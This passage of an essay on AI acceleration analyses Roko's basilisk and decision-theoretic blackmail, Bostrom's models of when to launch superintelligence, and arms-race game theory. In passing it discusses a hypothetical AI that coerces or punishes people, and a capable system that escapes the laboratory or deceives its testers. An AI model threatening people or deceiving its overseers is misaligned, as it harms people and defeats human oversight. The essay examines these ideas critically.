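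The finite version of this problem is called Pascal's mugging, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both written about it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. Someone tells it that he controls the universe and will eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it hands over a tiny amount of resources. Even if it gives his story a probability of only one in a trillion, it may calculate that it should comply. It would then have to do the same for the next person with a similar story, which is a reason to distrust this way of calculating. Ignoring all small probabilities would also be a mistake, because people sensibly insure their houses against fire. But insurers can estimate the risk of fire from thousands of past cases, while there are no recorded cases of an AI punishing people who were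 reluctant to donate.

The basilisk is also a weaker argument than Pascal's wager, because people's choices affect whether a punishing AI will exist but not whether God does. If nobody gave in to the threat by helping to build the AI, there would be nothing to fear. One frightened person cannot count on everyone else to refuse, but by giving in she makes the danger a little worse for them.

### Why carry out the threat?

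Once the AI exists, nothing it does can change how soon people built it, so torturing those who didn't help would use up resources and gain it nothing. In a 2014 explanation on Reddit, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk, and it is decisive for an AI that follows causal decision theory.

But he did not think it was decisive for every AI. An AI that would take one box in Newcomb's problem might carry out a threat for the same reason, as Bob did. It might see punishment as part of a policy whose benefits came earlier, when people predicted the policy and obeyed.

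This works only if people's predictions depend on what the AI will really do. Alice had read Bob's program, but nobody has read the program of a future superintelligence. If the AI decided to spare everyone, people who had read about it on a website decades earlier would have been just as afraid. The AI would do best if they believed in the punishment and it never had to carry it out. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

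A defender could answer that predictions needn't be perfect. One-boxing yields more money on average even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss, so perhaps human guesses about AI also need to be only slightly better than chance. If punishment takes a superintelligence almost no resources, even a slight effect on human behaviour might justify it. This is the best reply available, but it hardly works for a benevolent AI, which would count the victims' suffering as an enormous harm. An indifferent AI would not weigh that suffering, but there is even less reason to think anybody can predict what it would do.

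### Refusing to pay

Yudkowsky's other main answer was to ignore all such threats while remaining open to bargains that benefit both sides. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), he and Nate Soares describe an agent called Fiona who faces a blackmailer able to predict her response. Fiona reasons that if she is the kind of agent who refuses to pay, the blackmailer will have predicted this and not threatened her. She therefore refuses, and no threat arrives. Similarly, an AI that knows a person will not respond to threats has nothing to gain by making one.

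A resolution to refuse could come too late, because the AI might base its prediction on records of what a person was like before she made it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, discusses a version of this problem called retro-blackmail. A follower of causal decision theory can commit herself to refusing future threats, but she sees no benefit in refusing when the prediction is based on her past self. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that lets her reason that her earlier self would have reached the same conclusion, and that a good predictor would therefore have expected her to refuse.

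A more serious reply is that people are not much like Fiona, since many give in to threats and few could be sure of what they would do. An AI might also commit itself first to punishing anyone who refuses, whatever happens, and leave people to choose between giving in and being punished. Yudkowsky has discussed such commitments in a different setting. Suppose he and another person have $10 to divide. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below five in six. The other person then gets a little less than $5 on average, and so gains nothing from the threat. But Yudkowsky's own average falls to about $3.33, so this policy is expensive for him if the other person makes the threat anyway.

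LessWrong's article concedes that nobody has worked out how to formally define a blackmail-free outcome, but adds that nobody has shown that followers of timeless or updateless decision theory would give in to blackmail. The basilisk's own abilities help a person who refuses, because if it can model her well enough to identify and punish her, it can probably also tell that the threat would not have moved her. RationalWiki points out that decision theories are not binding on human beings. A person whose theory requires her to obey an imaginary torturer can take that as a good reason to change the theory.

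### The ban

Yudkowsky replied to Roko's post with a furious comment, partly in capital letters, calling him an idiot. He said he was banning the post because it might give people horrible nightmares, and because thinking about distant superintelligences in enough detail might give them a motive to carry out blackmail, though he doubted anyone knew enough for this to happen. Within four hours of the post, he had deleted it and the whole discussion. He explained in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had already mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea.

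Roko left the site and deleted everything else he had written there. When he returned briefly a few months later, he wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to the basilisk. He put the probability of the harm he feared at around one in 500, so he seems to have been frightened at the time.

Yudkowsky later said he had never thought Roko was right about CEV. He said he was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get people tortured, had immediately published it. He explained that he deleted the post because some unknown variant of the idea might work, and reading it could not benefit anyone. This account fits most of what he wrote in 2010, including his doubt that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But his original comment also treated the general mechanism as a real reason for caution, so outsiders had some reason to think he believed more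 of it than he later admitted.

The ban backfired by making the idea famous. It also hid the many refutations users had posted, leaving frightened readers with little to reassure them, and some emailed RationalWiki's editors for help. One user who objected to the censorship threatened to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time Yudkowsky deleted a post. The user proposed to do this by sending right-wing bloggers emails that might lead to harmful regulation, but Yudkowsky did not give way.

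Bensinger argues that if someone might be able to repair the argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public, and that if nobody could, there was no point in continuing the ban. When the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk in 2014, users in the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd* praised Yudkowsky for admitting that the deletion had been a mistake. The site lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own article about the basilisk.

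### How many people believed it?

In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote in *Slate* that LessWrong's users were "freaked out" by the basilisk. He argued that it was dangerous to anyone committed to timeless decision theory, although nobody had shown that followers of the theory would give in to blackmail. Writers still use the idea as a convenient way to describe a whole subculture. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) calls it popular among hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists and "tech-industry guys", although it would be easier to defend the claim that it is familiar to them.

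Most of the evidence suggests few people accepted the argument. Bensinger reports that other users promptly rejected it, and Gwern Branwen, a writer and long-standing LessWrong user, thought only a few took it very seriously. But according to RationalWiki, some commenters on the original post believed that reading it had put them in greater danger, and others later discussed how to erase the traces of themselves that an AI might use to reconstruct them.

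The best figures come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong users and former users, which asked whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 79.4% said no, 8.8% said yes, and 11.8% said yes but only because they worried about everything. Respondents chose whether to take part, so they may not be typical. The question was also about anxiety, which people can feel about a threat they don't believe in. The survey shows that the idea upset a fair number of people, but it is very weak evidence of how many believed it and no evidence of how many worked on AI because of it.

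### Have accelerationists used it?

There is very little evidence that accelerationists have used the basilisk as a reason to hurry. Land took an interest in the affair and called Yudkowsky's angry comment "among the most gloriously gone texts of modern times". In 2014 he published a horror novella, *Phyl-Undhu*, which includes a technological cult that resembles LessWrong. If fear of the basilisk ever led people to build one, it would be a good example of what he calls hyperstition, a fiction that makes itself real. But his own case for acceleration rests on capitalism and the value of intelligence, not on the basilisk.

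Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director at Yudkowsky's institute, came closer. In 2013 he told fellow neoreactionaries that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously. That remark alone doesn't show whether he thought they should help a future AI or prevent it.

Interest in the basilisk brought together its most famous enthusiasts, Elon Musk and the musician Grimes. Grimes had put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video, and the basilisk later inspired her song "We Appreciate Power". None of this shows that either of them thought fear of punishment was a reason to build AI faster.

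Roko himself presented the danger in 2010 as a reason not to build a certain kind of AI, and ten years later he thought the many-gods objection defeated the basilisk argument. There is no good evidence that effective accelerationist writers have used the basilisk to argue for faster AI development. It would be a strange choice for a movement that wants people to welcome advanced AI, because anyone who took the threat seriously would have an obvious reason to oppose building it.

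## The lives lost to delay

Apart from fear of what superintelligence might do to anyone who delayed it, people can want it soon because it might save lives. If it could cure diseases and stop ageing, everyone who dies just before it arrives misses the chance of a far longer life. Yudkowsky made a rough version of this argument in 2000, using a figure of 150,000 deaths a day. Nick Bostrom worked it out much more carefully in 2003 and again in 2026, reaching different answers mainly because he counted different people each time.

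On an impersonal view, both people alive now and people whose existence depends on our choices count, so a future with trillions of happy people is much better than an empty one. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose count. Someone who holds this view can be horrified by the death of everyone alive, but would not count it as a further loss that their great-grandchildren will never be born.

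### Ten trillion lives a second

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom pointed out that stars are burning fuel that nobody is using, and estimated how many people could have lived on the energy. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, 10<sup>23</sup> people could live there at once. With lives of about a century, every second's delay in settling the supercluster means more than 10 trillion fewer lives. If the people were minds running on computers, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second, based on Bostrom's estimates that machines around a single star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second and that a brain needs about 10<sup>17</sup>.

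Bostrom advised anyone who wants as many good lives as possible to put reducing existential risk far ahead of speed, even though the lives lost to delay look like an overwhelming argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a ten-year delay in settling them loses only a tiny fraction of the time that extinction would lose. If the stars stay useful for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 10 million years, which is one per cent of that time.

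The comparison favours waiting only if waiting makes people safer. A ten-year delay that leaves AI no safer wastes ten years of starlight, and a nuclear war or an engineered plague could happen in the meantime. But the loss from a ten-year delay is so small compared with the loss from an AI catastrophe that, leaving those other dangers aside, reducing the chance of catastrophe by one in 100 million would justify the delay.

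Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people already here, by about 40 years each on average. He thought this would be a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease, so preventing it was not obviously more important than everything else. However, some people now alive might survive long enough to share in the settlement of the stars, perhaps living for billions of subjective years, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. They could miss it by dying in a catastrophe or of old age. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance safety against speed, and Bostrom did not calculate where the balance lies.

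### An operation on everyone

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tried to calculate the best time to build superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The surgery might kill the patient today, but without it the patient will die before long anyway, and if it works the patient will have many more years in better health. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this comparison is wrong because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. In reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

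His simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. He puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

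(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The general version also allows for the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly risk of death before AGI and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Someone with a constant yearly risk *m* can expect to live 1/*m* years, so never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if

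*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after superintelligence is twice as good, the threshold rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. If superintelligence only raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold falls to 33%, or to 67% if all 60 years are twice as good.

Bostrom assumes in his model that any launch that doesn't kill everyone gives everyone the longer life. This is a lot to assume, since the medicine might not work, or most people might not get it. Suppose a person who survives the launch has only a one in ten chance of living 1,400 years and otherwise lives the usual 40. Survivors then live 176 years on average, and launching still raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 77%. For that threshold to fall to 10%, the chance of the longer life would have to be about one in 300. Doubts about the medicine therefore weaken the argument less than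 one might expect, and most of the serious objections concern what Bostrom counts. He told a critic that he did not mean that a 97% risk was acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that level.

### How long to wait

Developers could delay the launch of superintelligence without abandoning it. If more research can make the launch safer, people may benefit from waiting, though some will die during the delay.

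Suppose the risk of catastrophe at launch is *p*₀ today and falls at a continuous rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is *p* = *p*₀ × e<sup>−*kt*</sup>. Waiting for one more year has roughly three effects on a person's life expectancy:

- The person probably lives through the year, which adds about 1 year.
- The launch becomes safer by *k* × *p*, which adds *k* × *p* × 1/*m*₁ years.
- The person has a chance *m*₀ of dying during the year and missing the launch, which costs *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) × 1/*m*₁ years.

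With a 50% risk and *k* = 0.1, for example, the year's wait adds about 1 + 70 years and costs 17.5, so it is well worth it. In general, waiting pays as long as the gains exceed the cost. Multiplying everything by *m*₁ and rearranging gives a simple rule: wait until *p* has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*),

then launch. If the risk is already below that level, launch now.

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and a 50% risk today, the best time depends heavily on *k*. If *k* is 0.01, the threshold is 69%, and today's risk is already below it, so the best time is now. If *k* is 0.1, the threshold is 19%, and the risk takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. If *k* is 1, the threshold is 2.4%, but the risk reaches it in about three years.

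The technical appendix in Bostrom derives the same rule. His results use the percentage by which the risk falls each year, so a 10% fall corresponds to a *k* of about 0.105 and a wait of 9.4 years. A *k* of 1 corresponds to a yearly fall of about 63%, and the three-year wait lies where it should, between his results for 50% and 90%:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 99% risk today |
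|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the results and found one mistake. For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, the paper gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

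The longest waits come when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. If progress is very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work. If it is very slow, more people die during the wait than the added safety would save. The rate of progress, *k*, is almost impossible to measure. We know how many people die each year, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a year of alignment research has prevented. Two people who agree about everything else can disagree about whether *k* is 0.01 or 0.1, and at a 50% risk the lower value implies launching today while the higher one implies waiting almost a decade.

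### Impatience, caution and wealth

In the basic model, a year of life in the year 3000 is worth as much as a year of life next year. With a discount rate of 3%, each later year counts for 3% less than the one before, and the threshold for launching falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k* + 0.03). For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years, because most of the 1,400 years are so far off that they hardly count.

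Making life after the launch better has the opposite effect. If it is twice as good and the discount rate stays the same, the best choice in that case is again to launch now. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, making life twice as good shortens the best wait from 11.3 years to 6.7, and making it ten times as good shortens the wait to 4.1. Further improvements make little difference. Even an infinitely good life would not justify launching immediately at a risk above about 34%, because waiting would still improve the chance of reaching it.

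Most people are also more cautious with their lives than the basic model assumes. Bostrom points out that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. He therefore uses estimates from health economics to adjust the model so that each additional year is worth a little less than the one before. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this change lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the launch still has a 21% chance of killing everyone. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best wait is 4.4 years and the launch risk is 48%.

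That may be too little caution. Ignoring discounting, a person with those preferences and 40 years left would accept a coin toss between dying today and living another 102 years. Some people would take the bet, but I expect most parents of small children would refuse it.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, studied a similar trade-off in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), but with wealth as the main benefit. In his model, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how long to run it. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly additional wealth matters less to people as they get richer.

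Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people today value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% risk of losing it then cancels out the 10% growth. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, that takes 40 years. By then, consumption has risen about 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If well-being levels off faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the planner should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

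So a fairly technical assumption about the value of money can change the acceptable risk from one in three to one in 25. But according to Bostrom, Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well. Someone who is already rich may have little use for more money but still badly want another 50 years of life. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on longer lives than on economic growth.

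### Priority to the worst off

Everyone gets the same launch date, but the best date for each person depends on how long they can expect to live. Suppose the risk is 50% and *k* is 0.1. For someone who can expect to live only five more years, the waiting rule gives a threshold of 66%. The risk is already below that, so the best time to launch is now. For someone with 70 years left, the threshold is 12%, and the best wait is about 14 years.

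Many philosophers hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and often cannot wait. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, which might seem to give them a reason to prefer delay.

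Bostrom also considers what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. The old would then have little to gain from a launch and the young would have a lot to lose, so the best date would be considerably later. He rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that usually come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over were willing to give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

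The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. Bostrom accepts that a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but replies that the grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for hers, and that these preferences roughly cancel out. That seems doubtful, because many grandparents would die for a grandchild, and few would want the child to take a large risk of death for them.

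### Move fast, then pause

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a model with two stages, one before AGI exists and one between its completion and its full deployment. He expects only moderate progress on safety in the first stage, because researchers cannot yet examine the AGI itself. Once they have it, they can test it and use it in their research, so they learn quickly until the easier problems run out.

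In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and researchers reduce the risk by 5% a year until then. After that, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. Research therefore removes about 23% of the risk in the five years before AGI and 48% of what is left in the first 16 months afterwards. If the risk of launching today would be 50%, the best pause lasts 16 months. If people could also bring AGI forward, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 16 months, launching about 1.3 years from now instead of 6.3. At an initial risk of 80%, however, bringing AGI forward is no longer worthwhile.

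Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also thinks the length of the pause should depend on what researchers discover. In another version of the model, researchers don't know at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. They run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and reduces the average risk at launch from 15% to just under 12%. In another, good test results let researchers launch about two years earlier, at a slightly higher risk.

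The case for hurrying to AGI depends on the burst of safety progress afterwards, and the 70% and 25% figures are assumptions. The model also assumes that all the danger comes at launch. But a system capable enough to be worth studying might escape from the laboratory or deceive its testers before then, in which case hurrying would bring forward both the danger and the chance to study the system.

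A pause also requires someone willing to stop once they have AGI. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead time for extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he admits that no company leads by more than a few months, so a 16-month pause would require rivals to agree. He worries that a government ban could push the work into military programmes and a worldwide ban could become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

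### Consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances, though he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most on AI. He objects that the model leaves out most of what people care about. He doubts that an average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He adds that people want things to go well after they die, and that he cares about generations that the model ignores.

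Häggström considers it paternalistic to argue that people are confused about their own interests and would accept the gamble if they thought harder, and he is unwilling to be paternalistic about a 95% chance of killing everyone. He thinks the builders of superintelligence need people's informed consent. Requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban, which he considers too much to ask, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree.

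Jan Kulveit made a related complaint in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that working out the odds can help the patient make it. He added that the real decision will probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so knowing which way to push it is useful.

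This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer the demand for consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but a person who objects to superintelligence would be exposed to its risks anyway. A defender can point out that delay is also imposed on people, since a majority that votes to wait takes the chance of a cure away from dying patients who would have accepted the risk. But most people think it is worse to expose someone to a deadly danger than to fail to provide a cure, which gives those who refuse a stronger claim than those who want to hurry.

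Some readers went further than Bostrom. One commenter argued that a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine harms patients, much as a gunman would by stopping a surgeon from operating. Another answered that failing to develop a cure is different from causing the disease, and that nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before a discovery. The first commenter reasonably replied that the scientist chooses to stop, whereas the companies would be forced to. But it is also reasonable to stop a surgeon whose operation might kill everyone in the hospital. The commenter admitted that the case for acceleration depended largely on the risk being low, and the gunman comparison is much more persuasive on that assumption.

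Häggström also complains that Bostrom has given himself a "deniability clause", which lets him answer anyone who objects to the recklessness of his conclusions by saying that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom said something close to this on LessWrong, where he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view and so was worth studying separately. He also conceded that people might well quote the paper carelessly. His defence would be more convincing if the paper restated the assumption throughout. Instead, it says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, which is true only if one leaves out everybody who might live later.

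### Who bears the risk

According to a footnote in the paper, the risk of doom can mean the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. One LessWrong commenter used this to propose a grim alternative. Suppose we could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97% for certain. Almost anyone would call this an atrocity, but in the simple model it is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of saving everyone. The commenter added that if we care even slightly about later generations, the launch is worse, because the atrocity leaves survivors who can have children.

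Bostrom answered that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. He also pointed out that choosing the survivors by lottery would still leave some people with vastly more than others. The distinction between killing and allowing applies well to a bystander, but less well to the company that switches the system on. The point about inequality is hard to accept as a reason for preferring the launch, because the launch would probably make people equal only by killing everyone.

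Another commenter objected that death is not the worst possible result. The owners of a superintelligence that obeyed them might dominate everyone else forever, and people might live for centuries in conditions worse than death. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the threshold would fall from 97% to just under 49%. Bostrom's model leaves out such outcomes because it counts every failure as zero.

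### Other ways to save lives

The surgery comparison also assumes that there is no other treatment. Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance of a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence. He does consider what would follow from one. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch and face less risk of dying in that time than they would in ten years at today's rate. Under the waiting rule, with a 50% risk and a *k* of 0.01, the best choice would change from launching now to waiting 56 years if medicine raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200.

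Other commenters brought up cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, someone who dies in 2030 may still benefit from a superintelligence launched in 2080, and delay does far less harm. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or in research on ageing would be a reason to wait longer. He thought there was a decent chance that existing preservation methods were good enough, but hardly anyone signs up for them. Research on ageing has been slow, though he hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

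His answer explains why he doesn't rely on these alternatives. But an obvious policy for anyone moved by 170,000 deaths a day is still to spend far more on ageing research and use today's AI systems to help with it. This might save many of the same people without risking everyone's life.

### Counting later generations

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the paper's moral assumption was bad enough to spoil the whole exercise. He compared it to the outlook of someone who wants to avoid death and does not care who else dies, which he called "deeply sociopathic". He also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He is right about the arithmetic, since a medieval king who reasoned this way would have had reason to accept a gamble with a 3% chance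 of 1,400 years of life for all his subjects and a 97% chance of death for everyone on Earth.

Another commenter pointed out that the charge of selfishness is unfair, because a person-affecting utilitarian cares about every living stranger. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might exist in future millennia, so the impersonal view is even further than the person-affecting one from how they make decisions. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is not the same as being indifferent to extinction. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile tomorrow, even if they otherwise lived out their lives happily.

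Even modest concern for later generations lengthens the optimal wait before launch. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6%. The wait grew by at least four years in every case in the paper's table.

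Someone who holds a fully impersonal view would wait longer still. An earlier model that Bostrom cites replaces each person's yearly risk of death with humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% and *k* is 0.1, the best time to launch is when the risk from launching has fallen to about 1%, compared with 19% on the person-affecting view. Falling to 1% from a starting risk of 50% takes about 39 years. The wait is longer because, on the impersonal view, individual deaths are a reason to hurry only if they threaten the species.

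The philosopher Toby Ord raised a more general doubt in "On the Value of Advancing Progress" (2024). He imagines all future progress arriving a year earlier. If humanity will end on a fixed date whatever we do, we give up a year at today's standard of living and gain a year at the much higher standard of the distant future. But if technology eventually destroys us, faster progress may also bring the end a year earlier, in which case we lose the year at today's standard without gaining the later one.

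Ord concluded that we know too little about how humanity will end to be confident that faster progress is good overall. He suggested changing which kinds of progress come first. For AI, this might mean speeding up safety research more than capabilities. His argument is about the total value of human history, but a patient with five years to live would gain from an earlier cure even if humanity as a whole did not.

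## The claim that faster development is safer

Bostrom treats haste as a danger that people might accept in return for longer lives. Many accelerationists deny this trade-off because they think reaching superintelligence quickly would be safer than reaching it slowly. Yudkowsky believed this when he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnological weapons. More recent arguments are about rival countries, unused chips, how much safety people can afford, and how many companies own powerful AI.

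### The race

According to the race argument, somebody careful should build superintelligence before somebody worse does. It usually relies on what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine", which predicts that the first country or company to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all the others. As a case for hurrying, it goes like this:

1. Once AI can do most AI research, whoever is ahead will improve faster than anyone else, so even a small lead will grow.
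2. A large lead in AI brings a large military lead, for example through drone swarms, cyberattacks, or missile defences good enough to make nuclear weapons useless.
3. The leader can then shut down every other AI programme and stay on top indefinitely.
4. The leader will be able to control its own AI.
5. Some possible leaders would use this power much worse than others.
6. So the better ones should hurry.

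Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for the United States in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that a lead of only months could be decisive. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he wanted it to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits if China gave up the race. The lead would matter little if China could steal the technology, and *AI acceleration*, an article about the series, notes that Aschenbrenner considered security at the AI laboratories dangerously inadequate.

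The premise about control matters most, because it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence if nobody can control it. Amadori and colleagues identify this premise as the main difference between people who expect the winner to rule the world and people who expect the winner's AI to escape and perhaps kill everyone.

Even if control is possible but uncertain, two countries can each have good reason to race and both end up worse off. Suppose each values a controlled superintelligence of its own at 100, one controlled by its rival at 20, and a superintelligence that nobody controls at 0. The chance of losing control is 10% if both countries are careful, 30% if only one races and 50% if both do. A country that races alone finishes first, and otherwise each has an even chance. Their expected values, with A's first, are:

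| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 54, 54 | 14, 70 |
| **A races** | 70, 14 | 30, 30 |

If B is careful, A gets 70 by racing and 54 by being careful. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and 14 by being careful. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with 30 each, when they could have had 54 each if both had been careful.

The numbers are invented, but changing them shows what the argument depends on. If each country valued its rival's victory at 60 instead of 20, being careful would be slightly better whatever the other did, by 72 to 70 or by 42 to 40. The better choice changes from racing to being careful at about 56, so racing makes sense here only if losing to the other side would be very bad.

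Suppose instead that losing the race is still worth 20 but racing is more dangerous, with a 50% chance of losing control if one country races and 80% if both do. Each country then does best by copying the other. Reliable inspections might then be enough to keep both careful, whereas with the numbers in the table a treaty would also have to punish cheating.

The table also assumes that neither country can react to the other. If B is careful now but would start racing if it saw A do so, A's real choice is between 54 and 30. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the United States may be in roughly this position. They think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

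The three risks in their title are that a rival overtakes you, that the race starts a war, and that humanity loses control of AI altogether. The table does not include war. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two governments might both go to war expecting to win. A government that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage might attack first. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which the two powers might fight over anyway. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that the race would start a war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another's data centres over activity that looks harmless.

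Extra danger does not necessarily change either side's decision. If both sides racing added a one-in-ten chance of a war worth 0 to both, each side's payoff would fall from 30 to 27, which is still better than 14.

### Amodei's buffer

Dario Amodei accepted much of the race argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued, much as Yudkowsky once had against bans, that others would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade the autocracies to stop. He also thought that a dictatorship with powerful AI might be almost impossible to overthrow, which would justify assigning a low value to losing the race.

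But he also wanted democracies to stop selling China chips and the machines that make them, which would slow China down for a few years. The democracies could then "spend" this buffer on building AI more carefully and still win comfortably. Anthropic similarly argues that the democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. A lead makes development safer only if the leader uses some of it to slow down. If the lead is worth three years, for example, the democracies could use two of them to work on safety.

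The plan does less to address races between companies, which Amodei hoped to manage through industry standards and regulation. Anthropic has long argued that a careful company should be among the leaders, but every company can think of itself as the careful one. If five companies hurry for this reason, even sincerely, together they leave less time for safety than any of them wanted.

By September, Amodei had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He explained that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it was getting better at building its successors. Others in the industry also supported pacing. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki hoping that voluntary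 slowdowns would become commonplace. IFP, an American think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to prepare for internationally coordinated pacing.

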